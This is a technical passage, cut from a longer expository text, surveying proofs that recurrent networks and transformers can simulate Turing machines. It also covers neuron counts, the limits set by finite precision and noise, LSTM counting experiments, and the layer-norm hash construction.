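| Top symbol and emptiness of each stack, and whether the machine is in its initial state, with copies of the other states and both stacks | s + 7 | 91 |
| Every combination of a state with the stack readings, with copies of the top symbols and stacks | 9s + 13 | 769 |
| The next state, and four candidates for each stack | s + 8 | 92 |
| The new state, and the sum of the candidates for each stack | s + 2 | 86 |

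Most of the neurons detect combinations of a state and a reading of the two stacks. Each stack can be empty, have 0 on top or have 1 on top, so the two stacks have nine possible readings, and each of the s + 1 states needs nine detectors. Only two neurons in the last level store the tape, and copies of them carry it through the other levels.

All the neurons update at every tick, so the four levels run four computations at once, each one tick apart from the next. If the real computation starts at tick 0, the other three start from levels whose activations are all zero. Those zeros also encode the initial state with two empty stacks, so one of these spurious computations could switch on the halting neuron at the wrong time.

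A counter prevents this. Its four neurons pass a single 1 around a ring, so each is on every fourth tick. The counter sends the halting neuron a strong negative input at every tick that isn't a multiple of four. When the halting neuron switches on, the machine has halted, and the first stack contains the answer.

Sixteen more neurons handle input and output. The input arrives one bit at a time on a data line D, while a second line V carries a 1 for as long as the input lasts. A neuron with the update

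y⁺ = σ(y/4 + D/2 + 1/4 + V − 1)

pushes each bit onto a stack as it arrives, and V − 1 inhibits the neuron when the input has ended. The bits arrive in reverse order, so the first symbol of the input ends up on top. Eleven neurons unpack the answer at the end and can reset the network.

The network has 12s + 50 neurons. If the machine takes T steps, the network starts to output the answer after 4T updates, plus a number of updates proportional to the input's length.

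The proof constructs a separate network for each Turing machine, so Siegelmann and Sontag get a universal network by applying it to a universal machine. They start from Minsky's machine with seven states and four symbols, then use Claude Shannon's method to reduce the alphabet to two symbols, which raises the number of states to 63. They estimate that the two-stack version needs s = 84, which gives 1,058 neurons, a figure they call very conservative.

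The weights are rational numbers, so the network has a finite description and a program can simulate it. Some weights must be fractions, because if all weights are integers and the network starts from zeros and ones, every weighted sum is an integer, σ turns it into 0 or 1, and the network is again a finite automaton. Siegelmann proves that networks with rational weights recognise exactly the languages in P if the number of updates is polynomial in the input length, while arbitrary real weights would let them compute functions that no program can.

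### The unrolled network

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of updates can be drawn as a circuit, with one copy of its N neurons for each update and each copy connected to the next. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that T updates give a circuit of NT gates, each computing σ, with essentially the same weights in every copy. The universal network has 1,058 neurons and takes four updates to simulate each machine step, so each step adds 4,232 gates.

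They call these circuits "super-uniform". A program that prints them only has to copy the same matrix as many times as the computation requires, so the wiring and weights can't encode anything about the solution for longer inputs.

The TC0 limit on transformers with a fixed number of layers does not apply to recurrent networks that run more updates on longer inputs. Unrolling such a network gives a deeper circuit for a longer input, even though the number of weights stays the same.

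### Faster and smaller networks

The 1991 version of the proof used three stacks that hold only one kind of symbol, so each stack is a counter. A count of s is stored as the binary fraction with s ones after the point. Adding one maps q to q/2 + 1/2, subtracting one maps it to 2q − 1, and σ(2q) tests whether the count is zero. Siegelmann and Sontag gave a rough upper limit of 100,000 neurons for a universal network of this kind.

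The greater drawback of using counters is that they are slow. A counter that represents a tape of n binary symbols may have to hold a number near 2ⁿ, and it can change by only one at each step. A note accompanying *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) acknowledges the exponential slowdown. The base-4 code avoids this slowdown because one affine operation adds or removes a whole symbol.

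In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag made the simulation faster and the network smaller. They proved that a network can simulate any machine with several stacks in real time, meaning one update per machine step, and reported a universal network of 886 neurons. The derivation in Siegelmann's thesis shows where the savings come from. It also shows that the 886-neuron count belongs to a two-level construction, an intermediate step toward the real-time proof.

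The main level of the two-level network represents each stack with four neurons, one for each candidate value, and only one of the four can be nonzero. Eight more neurons per stack hold the top symbol and the emptiness test for each candidate, so these readings are available at the same tick as the new stacks. A hidden level combines the readings with the state to determine the next candidates. For s = 84, the main level has 108 neurons and the hidden level has 762. Input and output use another 16, for a total of 886.

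With two levels, the network still needs two updates per machine step. To remove one, Siegelmann leaves out the clipping in the main level. That level then computes only weighted sums, and two linear maps in a row can merge into one. But without clipping, the stack readings are no longer exactly 0 or 1, so Siegelmann widens the gaps. For two stacks she uses base 40 with the digits 31 and 39, and scales the reading of the top so that a 1 gives a number between 5 and 10, and a 0 gives a number of −30 or less. A detector adds up at most four readings. If one is negative, it outweighs the other three, and the hidden level clips the sum to 0.

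Later constructions are much smaller. *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues, 2015) simulates Minsky's machine directly, with its seven states and four symbols, using 259 neurons. Two of the neurons hold the coordinates of a point in the unit square. The horizontal coordinate encodes the machine's state and the tape to the left of the head, and the vertical coordinate encodes the rest of the tape. Each machine step depends only on the state, the scanned symbol and the symbol to its left. These have 7 · 4 · 4 = 112 combinations, each corresponding to a rectangle in the square, and within each rectangle the step is a single affine map.

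In this network, 32 threshold neurons determine which rectangle contains the point. Each rectangle has two ReLU neurons that apply its map, and a strong negative bias keeps them at zero unless the threshold neurons for both their column and their row cancel it. The machine has halted when the point stops moving. The rectangles touch, so the code needs no gaps, but the threshold neurons have to make the kind of sharp comparison that Siegelmann wanted to avoid. Carmantini and colleagues also say that one obstacle to training such networks is that they are not differentiable end to end. They later extended the method to other models of computation in *A modular architecture for transparent computation in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016).

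Carmantini and colleagues compare their 259-neuron network with an earlier one of 886 neurons, but networks smaller than both were already known. *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999) cites universal networks without products that have 96 neurons (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) and 25 neurons (Indyk, 1995).

If a network can multiply neuron values, nine neurons are enough to simulate any Turing machine. Siegelmann and Margenstern show this by simulating a tag system, which repeatedly reads the first letter of a word, deletes the first two letters, and appends a string determined by the letter it read. Six neurons hold bits and three hold fractions. One fraction encodes the word and another the list of strings to append. New letters go at the far end of the word, so the third fraction keeps track of the word's length. It equals 4^(−ℓ)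 when the word's code has ℓ digits, and multiplying it by a new digit puts that digit in the right place. Tag systems can simulate every Turing machine but are much slower, so the nine-neuron network is slow too. Products reduce the number of neurons needed without extending what a network can compute.

### Smooth activation functions

All these constructions rely on neurons that can output exactly 0. A smooth sigmoid such as

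σ(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1

approaches −1 and 1 but never reaches them. Even if two neurons held perfect bits, a third could not compute their AND exactly, and its error would depend on which bits they were. In a recurrent network, such errors feed back into the numbers that store the tape. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996), in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, proved that networks with this activation function are universal all the same, using a machine designed to keep its errors small.

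Their "alarm clock machine" has a fixed number of clocks, each of which rings at regular intervals, and a control unit that is inactive until a clock rings. The control unit then receives only the rings of the last few ticks, and it can delay a clock or lengthen its period. The machine stores data in the timing of the rings. A clock stores the number n by ringing n ticks after a reference clock, and delaying it by one tick adds one to the number. To compare two numbers, the machine uses auxiliary clocks whose period is one tick longer, so their rings shift relative to the other clocks each round and eventually coincide with one number's clock before the other's.

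Kilian and Siegelmann prove that these machines are universal by reducing Turing machines to counters and counters to clocks, which they build from neurons that count up and down. A neuron represents the count v by a value close to B^(−v), for some constant B above 2, and each update multiplies or divides the value by roughly B. As the count rises, the value approaches 0, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so its curvature causes less error. When the count returns to 0, the value comes close to 1, where a stable fixed point removes the accumulated error. Kilian and Siegelmann show that the value stays within 1 percent of its target between these corrections.

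The network also uses fixed points to store the directions in which the counters move. If a neuron feeds its own output back with weight 5, its update x⁺ = σ(5x) leaves three values unchanged: 0 and about ±0.986. A small deviation from either outer value shrinks at every update, so the neuron can hold one bit while the control unit is inactive. The control unit sends only a limited number of signals per round, which keeps the total error from each round below a fixed bound.

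Simulating T steps of a Turing machine again takes exponential time, 2^(O(T)) updates, because the construction stores the tape in counters that change by one at a time. Some weights in the published construction solve a transcendental equation, so they are not simple fractions like those of Siegelmann and Sontag, although Kilian and Siegelmann conjecture that rational weights are enough. The proof covers a broad class of activation functions that resemble the sigmoid in a few respects, such as being nearly linear around 0 and having two stable fixed points when the input weight is large enough.

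## Numerical precision and noise in recurrent networks

The universal network with 1,058 neurons stores the simulated tape as two stacks, each encoded in the digits of one number. The base-4 code uses two bits per symbol, so a stack of k symbols needs about 2k bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, enough for 12 symbols. A stack of thirteen zeros differs from a stack of twelve by only 2^(−26). Rounding removes that difference, so pushing more zeros no longer changes the number. A 64-bit number holds 26 symbols, but a stack of a million symbols needs about two million bits.

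Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, put the limit for 32-bit numbers at roughly 15 zeros. They also object that the proof lets the network read the whole input and then run for any number of further updates, whereas language-processing networks usually make one update per input symbol. And they think training is unlikely to find weights that depend on such delicate arithmetic.

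The proof requires unbounded precision but not infinite precision, because the numbers always have finitely many digits. But a program that runs the network has to process all of those digits, so an update that counts as one step in the model takes time proportional to the length of the tape.

At any fixed precision, the network has bounded memory, so it is a finite automaton. In 32-bit arithmetic, it could in principle have 2^33,856 states, but it simulates its machine correctly only while each stack holds at most 12 symbols.

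### Counting in LSTM networks

Storing a count takes far fewer bits than storing a stack. Counting to n takes about log₂ n bits, so the 24 bits that hold 12 stack symbols could instead hold a count up to 16,777,216. Weiss and colleagues show that only some common types of recurrent network can count this way.

The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, updates each memory cell c by

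cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ.

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate c̃ lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its previous output. With f = i = 1, a candidate of 1 adds one to the cell and a candidate of −1 subtracts one. With f = 1 and i = 0, the cell keeps its value. These settings are at the ends of the ranges, where the activation functions are nearly flat, so the network can reach them with large weights, and small errors hardly matter.

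The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler design from 2014, has one gate z where the LSTM has two:

hₜ = z · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) · h̃ₜ.

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. To count higher, the GRU would have to fit more values into the same interval and hold its gates at exact intermediate settings. Recurrent networks with a tanh activation have the same problem. Those with ReLU can count with one neuron for increments and another for decrements, but they are known to be hard to train.

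Weiss and colleagues trained ten-dimensional LSTMs and GRUs to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised up to n = 256, but the GRU made errors even within its training range, where above n = 38 it also accepted strings with one b too many. On strings of n a's, n b's and n c's, with n up to 50 in training, the LSTM worked up to n = 100, while the GRU accepted a string of 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's. On random test sets, the LSTM reached 100% accuracy on the first task and 98.6% on the second, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU.

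Plots of the LSTM's memory show one cell's value rising with each a and falling with each b. The LSTM fails on long strings because its gates do not quite reach 0 and 1. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the counter is off by one after 100 of each.

With a fixed number of bits, an LSTM is a finite automaton too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so a counter that goes up by 1 stops there. Weiss and colleagues call their networks finite-precision but let the counters grow without limit, which is why they conclude that ReLU networks can do unbounded counting. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as finite automata. For inputs of a few thousand symbols, the description by Weiss and colleagues is more useful, because a counter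 that goes up by 1 per symbol stays far below the limit.

Counters can't replace a stack when the network makes only one update per symbol. For example, they aren't enough to recognize palindromes with a marker in the middle, such as abbxbba. After n symbols, a machine with k counters has at most (2n + 1)^k combinations of counter values for each of its states. With ten states and two counters, it has at most 7,290 possible configurations after 13 symbols, but there are 8,192 strings of 13 a's and b's. Two different strings must therefore lead to the same configuration, and the machine will process any later symbols the same way for both. If it accepts the first string followed by x and the first string's reversal, it also accepts the second string with the same ending, which is not a palindrome.

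A machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine given unlimited time. But this doesn't avoid the precision problem, because a counter that encodes n binary tape symbols still needs about n bits.

### Growing memory modules

Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep the precision fixed and let the number of stored values grow. The network holds only the symbols nearest the tape head, at most p on each side. The rest of the tape is stored in two growing memory modules, one for each side. Each module is a stack of neurons that hold p symbols each.

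Suppose p = 3 and the left part of the tape, from the head outwards, reads A B C D E F G H. One neuron in the network encodes A B, and the module holds C D E in its top neuron and F G H in the one below. If the head moves two squares to the left, A and B pass to the right side and the network's neuron is empty. The module then pops C D E from its top neuron into the network. If the head instead moves two squares to the right, the first symbol to arrive fills the network's neuron, which then holds three symbols. The second triggers a push, which moves those three into the module and leaves only the new symbol in the network's neuron.

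The network controls each module through two of the module's neurons, a push neuron and a pop neuron. After every update, if the push neuron is above 0, the module stores that neuron's value in a new neuron and resets the push neuron to 0. If the pop neuron is 0, the module discards its top neuron and copies the value of the next one into the pop neuron. A guard neuron for each side counts the symbols the network currently holds, so that the network pushes and pops at the right times. Neurons deeper in the stack don't change until the head comes back to them, so an update takes the same time however long the tape is.

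For a machine with |Q| states and |Γ| symbols, the construction needs

2|Γ| + ⌈log₂|Q|⌉ + |Q||Γ| + 19

neurons and takes three updates per machine step. A universal machine with six states and four symbols gives 8 + 3 + 24 + 19 = 54 neurons, and p = 2 is enough. This small universal machine is slow, since simulating T steps of another machine takes it time of order T⁶.

With unbounded precision, the same method needs no modules and only 40 neurons. Chung and Siegelmann call the result the smallest Turing-complete recurrent network to date, although Indyk's 1995 network has 25 neurons.

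The 54 neurons alone are a finite automaton. Together with the modules, they resemble a Turing machine whose rule table is a neural network and whose tape is a supply of extra neurons. Without the modules, a fixed-precision network needs a number of neurons proportional to the tape length divided by p. Chung and Siegelmann group the Neural Turing Machine and the differentiable neural computer, two trainable networks with external memory, with these networks because their memory banks have a fixed size.

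Their proof extends to several earlier designs that attach a stack to a recurrent network, since those stacks can simulate the modules. Some of these stacks are differentiable, so gradient descent can train them. The growing modules are not differentiable, because a push either happens or does not. Chung and Siegelmann leave training them to later work.

### An infinite answer table in one weight

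Recurrent networks with infinitely precise real weights are more powerful than Turing machines. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) proved this by storing a circuit for every input length in the digits of a single weight.

The weight encodes the circuits in base 9 using only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which leaves gaps like those in the base-4 stack code. An 8 marks the start of each circuit, a 6 the start of each level, and a 0 the start of each gate. The next two digits give the gate's type. After them comes one digit for each gate in the level below, which is 4 if that gate is an input and 2 if it isn't. For example, 022242 describes a NOT gate that takes its input from the second of three gates.

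On an input of length n, a subnetwork of 16 neurons shifts through the digits until it has passed n eights, then copies out the circuit that follows. A second subnetwork evaluates this circuit on the input. The whole network has roughly 1,000 neurons, and all its other weights are rational.

With a polynomial number of updates, such networks recognise exactly the languages that have circuits of polynomial size, a class called P/poly. P/poly has no uniformity condition, so it includes some languages that no program can decide. With exponentially many updates, the networks can recognise every language, because a circuit of exponential size can list the answers for all 2ⁿ inputs of length n.

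All of this power comes from the digits of the weight. No program can generate them if the language is undecidable, and random digits would almost surely not help with any particular undecidable question. Siegelmann later worked with Balcázar and Gavaldà to measure how much information the weights contain, as described on UMass' *Super-Turing Computation* page. They found a hierarchy of classes between P, for rational weights, and P/poly, for arbitrary real weights.

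The information can also be stored in how a weight changes over time. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) showed that networks with rational weights reach the same power if the weights can switch between two values. They put no constraint on the pattern of switches, so an infinite sequence of switches can encode the same table as an infinite sequence of digits.

A run of limited length uses only some of the digits of each number. In a network with clipped linear neurons, each update multiplies an error by at most some constant K, so an initial error ε grows to at most about K^T · ε after T updates. Storing roughly T log₂ K + 2 bits of each number is enough to keep the error below ¼. Siegelmann and Sontag use this argument to show that T updates never need more than a number of bits proportional to T. For any given time limit, a network with real weights can therefore be replaced by one with rational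 weights that produces the same outputs.

Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights by comparing them to physical constants such as the stiffness of a spring, which affect a system's long-run behavior even if nobody can measure them exactly. They also describe their networks as mildly robust, because for every running time T some level of error is harmless, but by the estimate above that level may shrink exponentially as T grows. They concede that their results may not be relevant to human cognition, since researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices.

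### The effect of noise

Noise in physical devices doesn't shrink as the computation gets longer. In the base-4 stack code, each pop multiplies q, and any error in q, by 4. An error of one part in a million grows to more than 1, the entire range of q, after ten pops.

Maass and Orponen (1997), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that no encoding can avoid this problem. In their model, a random disturbance shifts the network's state after every update, and the network must give the right answer with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some fixed ρ above 0. They assume that the set of possible states is bounded and that the noise's probability density has no arbitrarily sharp peaks. Even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited computing time, such a network can recognise only regular languages, the ones that finite automata recognise.

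Their proof uses the probability distribution over states that each input string produces. If two strings produce nearly the same distribution, no continuation can make the network reliably accept one and reject the other, because further noisy updates never increase the distance between distributions. The noise also gives every distribution at least a fixed degree of smoothness. On a bounded set, finitely many such distributions can approximate all the others, so the network can distinguish only finitely many classes of strings, and these classes serve as the states of a finite automaton.

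Casey had claimed this result in 1996 for noise of limited size and perfectly reliable outputs. Maass and Orponen found a mistake in his proof, which assumed that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many separate regions. The interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample, since it contains infinitely many separate intervals, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on.

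The theorem does not cover networks whose memory grows, because their states do not fit in a bounded set of fixed dimension. Growing modules also limit the amplification of errors, since each neuron holds only p symbols. Chung and Siegelmann's module would still need changes to work with noise, because it pushes whenever the push neuron is above 0, and even a tiny disturbance could trigger a push.

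How much a network can do within the regular languages depends on the kind of noise. If the noise never moves a neuron by more than some small amount, a recurrent network can recognise any given regular language without error, as Maass and Orponen also prove. Gaussian noise has no such maximum. Maass and Sontag (1998), in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under Gaussian noise there is some fixed r such that a recurrent network's answer on any string of at least r symbols depends only on the last r. Such a network can recognise the binary strings that end with 0, but not those that begin with 0.

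This is because Gaussian noise can move the network from any state to near any other. At each update, with some probability c that is the same for all states, the next state comes from a distribution that does not depend on the past. After r updates, the chance that the network still has any trace of earlier symbols is at most (1 − c)^r. If c is 0.01 and the network has to be right 75% of the time, only the last 69 symbols can matter.

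In practice c can be extremely small. If only noise of ten standard deviations can flip a stored bit, a flip happens about once in 10²³ updates, so a network could remember the first symbol of any realistic input. Noise is a much more serious problem for a long stack stored in a single number, because even small deviations corrupt the lower symbols.

Training with noise can lead networks to use codes that tolerate it. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a small amount of noise to the activation function while training recurrent networks on regular languages. The neurons' activations moved towards the ends of their range, where a small disturbance has little effect on the output. The network's states then formed separate clusters that behaved like the states of a finite automaton.

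## How attention can simulate a Turing machine's tape

A recurrent network has to store the simulated tape in its state vector, as the digits of a few numbers. A transformer that generates its output step by step can store the tape in that output instead, because attention can read everything generated so far. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) used this in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* to prove that transformers are Turing complete.

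Each output of the network records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol under the head and the direction of the last move. The network never stores the tape, but these records are enough to recover any cell, because a cell holds whatever the machine wrote there on its latest visit. A cell the machine has never visited still holds its input symbol or a blank.

### One machine step in three layers

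The proof uses the original 2017 transformer design, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the whole input at once, without a mask, and computes a key and a value for each position. The decoder generates the outputs. In each decoder layer, self-attention reads the outputs so far, cross-attention reads the encoder's keys and values, and a feed-forward network processes the result. A residual connection adds the output of each of these steps to its input.

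Pérez and colleagues assume a machine that starts in cell 0, just left of the input, and moves right across the input until it reaches the first blank. It moves at every step and never goes left of cell 0. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this kind.

Suppose the decoder has generated outputs 0 to t − 1. It computes output t as follows:

1. In the first layer, cross-attention fetches the input symbol at position t, or the last input symbol if the input is shorter than that. The feed-forward network applies the transition rule to the latest state and scanned symbol, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the move. It does the same for every earlier step.
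2. In the second layer, self-attention gives every step the same weight and returns the average move, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. Since the machine started in cell 0, its moves add up to the number of the cell it is about to scan. If that cell is c, the average is c/t.
3. In the third layer, hard attention finds the latest earlier step at which the head was on cell c. It copies the symbol that the machine wrote at that step, along with the step's number.

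A final feed-forward network chooses the symbol under the head and assembles the output.

As in the recurrent networks, the transition rule needs one neuron for each state-symbol pair. Only the neuron for the current pair is active, and a matrix with one row per pair maps it to the machine's action.

The third layer is harder, because the network only has the cell numbers as fractions with different denominators. The positional encoding helps by supplying the numbers 1, i, 1/i and 1/i² at position i. Write cⱼ for the cell under the head at step j. The query for output t and the key for step j are

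query: (cₜ/t, 1/t, 1/(3t²)),

key: (1/(j + 1), −cⱼ/(j + 1), 1/(j + 1)²),

and their dot product is

(cₜ − cⱼ) / (t(j + 1)) + 1 / (3t²(j + 1)²).

The score is minus the absolute value of this product, so attention picks the step whose product is closest to 0. The first term is 0 exactly when step j was on the right cell. The second term is smaller for later steps, so if several steps were on that cell, attention picks the latest. The second term is also too small to make attention pick a step on the wrong cell, because the product is at most 1/(3t²) for a matching step and its absolute value is at least 2/(3t²) for any other step.

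The final network then has three cases to distinguish:

- *The machine is still crossing the input.* Cross-attention returns the position of the symbol it fetched as well as the symbol. If that position is t, the symbol under the head is the fetched one.
- *The cell is new.* If t is past the end of the input and the third layer picked step t − 1, the symbol is a blank. Step t − 1 can't be a real match, because the head moves at every step. When no step matches, the new cell lies to the right of all the others, and the latest step comes closest to 0.
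- *The machine has been there before.* In all other cases, the symbol is the one that the third layer copied.

The network has one encoder layer and three decoder layers. To simulate a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, it uses vectors with 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries. A machine with ten states and three symbols needs 43 entries per vector, however long the tape gets.

### A run that returns to cell 2

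Suppose a Turing machine is given the input a b, in cells 1 and 2. It moves right, replacing each letter with its capital, until it reaches the first blank, in cell 3. There it writes C and turns back, so after cell 0 the head visits cells 1, 2, 3 and 2.

| Output | Average move | Cell | Cross-attention returns | Third layer picks | Symbol under the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | a, from position 1 | Step 0 | a, from the input |
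| 2 | 2/2 | 2 | b, from position 2 | Step 1 | b, from the input |
| 3 | 3/3 | 3 | b, from position 2 | Step 2, the latest | Blank |
| 4 | 2/4 | 2 | b, from position 2 | Step 2, which wrote B | B |

The final network doesn't use the third layer for outputs 1 and 2. For outputs 3 and 4, the third layer selects step 2. At output 3, step 2 is the latest step, so selecting it marks the cell as new. At output 4, the latest step is step 3, so step 2 is a real match. The dot products at output 4 for steps 0 to 3 are about 0.52, 0.13, 0.002 and −0.06, and the one for step 2 is closest to 0.

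Suppose the machine now writes D over the B, moves right to cell 3 and comes back. For output 6, steps 2 and 4 both match cell 2. Their products are 1/972 and 1/2,700, so attention picks step 4, which has the smaller product, and retrieves the D.

The repetition in this construction comes from generating outputs one at a time. The encoder runs once, but the same three decoder layers run again after each output. A machine that takes T steps needs T passes through these layers, which must run in sequence because each pass reads the output of the one before.

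The journal version, *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), requires every output to encode a letter from a finite alphabet. The construction meets this requirement. With ten states, three symbols and two directions, only 60 different outputs are possible after the first, so no output can store the tape in its digits. Only the positions and the fractions made from them need more bits as the computation runs. After a million steps, the fractions in the third layer's scores have denominators of up to about 3 · 10²⁴, which take 82 bits. A recurrent network that stores a million tape symbols in one number needs about two million bits.

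Unlike a practical transformer, the model puts an absolute value into the attention score, uses feed-forward networks with more layers than usual and relies on hard attention. According to the journal version, hard attention is crucial to the proof in its current form because the network has to access one specific position.

### What a transformer can compute from proportions

All the lookups in this proof depend on the positional encoding. Pérez and colleagues show that without it, a transformer with an unmasked encoder responds only to the proportions of the symbols in its input. Suppose a second input contains every symbol 1.5 times as often as the first. Attention averages over all occurrences, so the sum of the weighted values and the sum of the weights both grow by a factor of 1.5, and the average stays the same. Each symbol therefore gets the same vector in both inputs at every layer.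 The decoder can access the input only by attending to these vectors, so it generates the same outputs for both.

The strings aabb and aaabbb have the same proportions of a's and b's, but the first has two a's and the second has three. No transformer of this kind can test whether the number of a's is even, no matter how many outputs it generates, although a finite automaton can do so with only two states. But an average over the input is enough for the same transformers to test whether a string has more a's than b's, which no finite automaton can do.

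At fixed precision, the transformer still cannot distinguish some texts with the same proportions of symbols, even with positional encodings. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many encodings, so attaching them to the symbols just produces a larger alphabet. Suppose the encodings repeat every 100 positions, and a text of 100 symbols contains a single a. Writing that text twice gives two a's but keeps the same proportions of each pair of symbol and encoding, so the transformer cannot tell the two texts apart. Pérez and colleagues use this argument to conclude that their transformers are not Turing complete at fixed precision.

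Limited precision also makes the lookups fail. The standard 16-bit floating-point format rounds 2,049 to 2,048, so cross-attention could no longer distinguish those two input positions. Later constructions work with constant precision if the context window grows with the machine's memory.

The proportion argument applies only if the encoder reads all positions at once. *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal, 2020) proved that transformers without positional encodings are Turing complete if a mask limits step t to the first t input symbols. The decoder must read the input symbols in order, one at a time, and it finds the current one by tracking how the proportions change. After a start marker, an *a* and a *b*, each symbol makes up a third of the text. If the next symbol is another *b*, the proportions become 1/4,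 1/4 and 2/4. Only the newest symbol's share can rise, so a rise identifies that symbol. Hard attention then selects every *b* so far and averages them, which gives *b* because the copies are identical.

So a mask can replace positional encodings as far as computability goes, but doing so may change what a network learns. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer to copy sentences of 5 to 12 words. The transformer with absolute positional encodings learned that the thirteenth token always ends the sentence, so it never produced more than 12 words. The one with only a mask did better on longer sentences, although it also got worse at the greatest lengths.

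### The layer-norm hash

Current language models usually have only a decoder, which reads the input and its own generated tokens as one text. They also apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length, so the vector cannot hold an unbounded number such as i. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) adapted the log construction to such models.

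Each token the network generates records the state entered, the symbols written and the tape-head moves in one machine step. There are finitely many possible records, so they can serve as an ordinary vocabulary. The network doesn't need positional encodings, because an attention head can compute 1/i at position i by averaging over the i earlier tokens, with a value of 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else.

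As before, averaging the moves gives a cell number divided by a count that differs from position to position. Pérez and colleagues dealt with these denominators through a special score function and the terms in their positional encoding. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation itself to remove them. Layer normalisation, without its learned scale and shift, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides the result by its length. The layer-norm hash of two numbers x and y is

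φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

The four entries add up to 0, so the mean is 0 and only the division by the length remains. For any positive i,

φ(x/i, 1/i) = (1/i)(x, 1, −x, −1) / ((1/i)√(2x² + 2))

= (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2) = φ(x, 1).

The count i cancels, leaving a vector that depends only on x. In the run above, the head was on cell 2 at two steps. The network had the fractions 2/2 and 1/2 at the first of these steps and 2/4 and 1/4 at the second, and both pairs give the hash (2, 1, −2, −1)/√10.

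To compare two cells q and k, attention takes the dot product of their hashes, which is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

This equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise, because (q² + 1)(k² + 1) exceeds (qk + 1)² by (q − k)². An ordinary dot product can therefore do the lookup, with no absolute value in the score. When q = 2, the score is 1 for cell 2, about 0.990 for cell 3 and about 0.949 for cell 1.

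For neighbouring cells near position x, the product falls short of 1 by about 1/(2x⁴), a gap that shrinks quickly as x grows. For cells 999 and 1,000, it is about 5 · 10⁻¹³. The number of bits needed to detect the gap grows like log x. Merrill and Sabharwal allow the network c log(n + t(n)) bits of precision for an input of length n and t(n) generated tokens.

The latest visit still has to win over earlier visits to the same cell. For this, the network subtracts a small penalty from each score. The penalty is larger for earlier positions, and it has to stay below the gap between neighbouring cells, so it must shrink about as fast as 1/i⁴. The network can't multiply 1/i by itself in an attention layer, but it can compute 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3) with four heads. Taking differences of these, then differences of the differences, and once more, gives

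6 / (i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)),

and dividing by 100 makes it small enough. (The first few positions need a separate rule.)

To recognise a new cell, the network copies the hash from the retrieved position along with the symbol. If the copied hash equals the current cell's hash, the lookup has found a real match. If not, the cell is blank. An average of several wrong hashes can't produce a false match, because a new cell on a work tape lies to one side of all the cells visited so far, and the first entry of the hash always increases with the cell number.

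The construction rests on three assumptions about the architecture:

- *Saturated attention.* This is another name for average-hard attention.
- *Strict causal masking.* Each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. Otherwise the lookup would always find a perfect match at its own position, which holds the hash of the very cell it is looking for.
- *Projected pre-norm.* Each layer can apply a linear map before it normalises. The hash needs this because it normalises four chosen numbers, whereas standard pre-norm normalises the entire vector.

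Merrill and Sabharwal call strict masking slightly nonstandard, and they credit David Chiang with noticing that an earlier version of their definition did not match standard pre-norm. Some of the lookups need several separately normalised pieces at once. Chiang showed that k + 1 layers with projected pre-norm can supply k such pieces, so these lookups require more layers but no further assumption.

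Under these assumptions, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine that runs for t(n) steps. To do so, it generates t(n) tokens, plus one for each symbol of the machine's output. The theorem covers running times up to any polynomial in n. The problems the transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it may generate.

### Which components are essential

Pérez and colleagues used residual connections throughout their 2019 proof and left open whether transformers need them to be Turing complete. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that only one of them is essential. Their proof is shorter because their transformer simulates a recurrent network instead of a Turing machine. The decoder's output vector contains the recurrent network's state h. At each step, cross-attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward network computes the new h. With positional encodings, one encoder layer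 and one decoder layer with a single head are enough.

Three parts of the transformer are indispensable:

- Cross-attention, because the decoder has no other access to the input.
- The decoder's feed-forward network, because no other part can compute something new from the input and the earlier results.
- The residual connection around cross-attention, because it carries the old state past that step.

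The encoder's attention, the encoder's feed-forward network and the decoder's self-attention only have to pass a vector along unchanged. The residual connection around each one can also do this, so in each case the network needs only one of the two.

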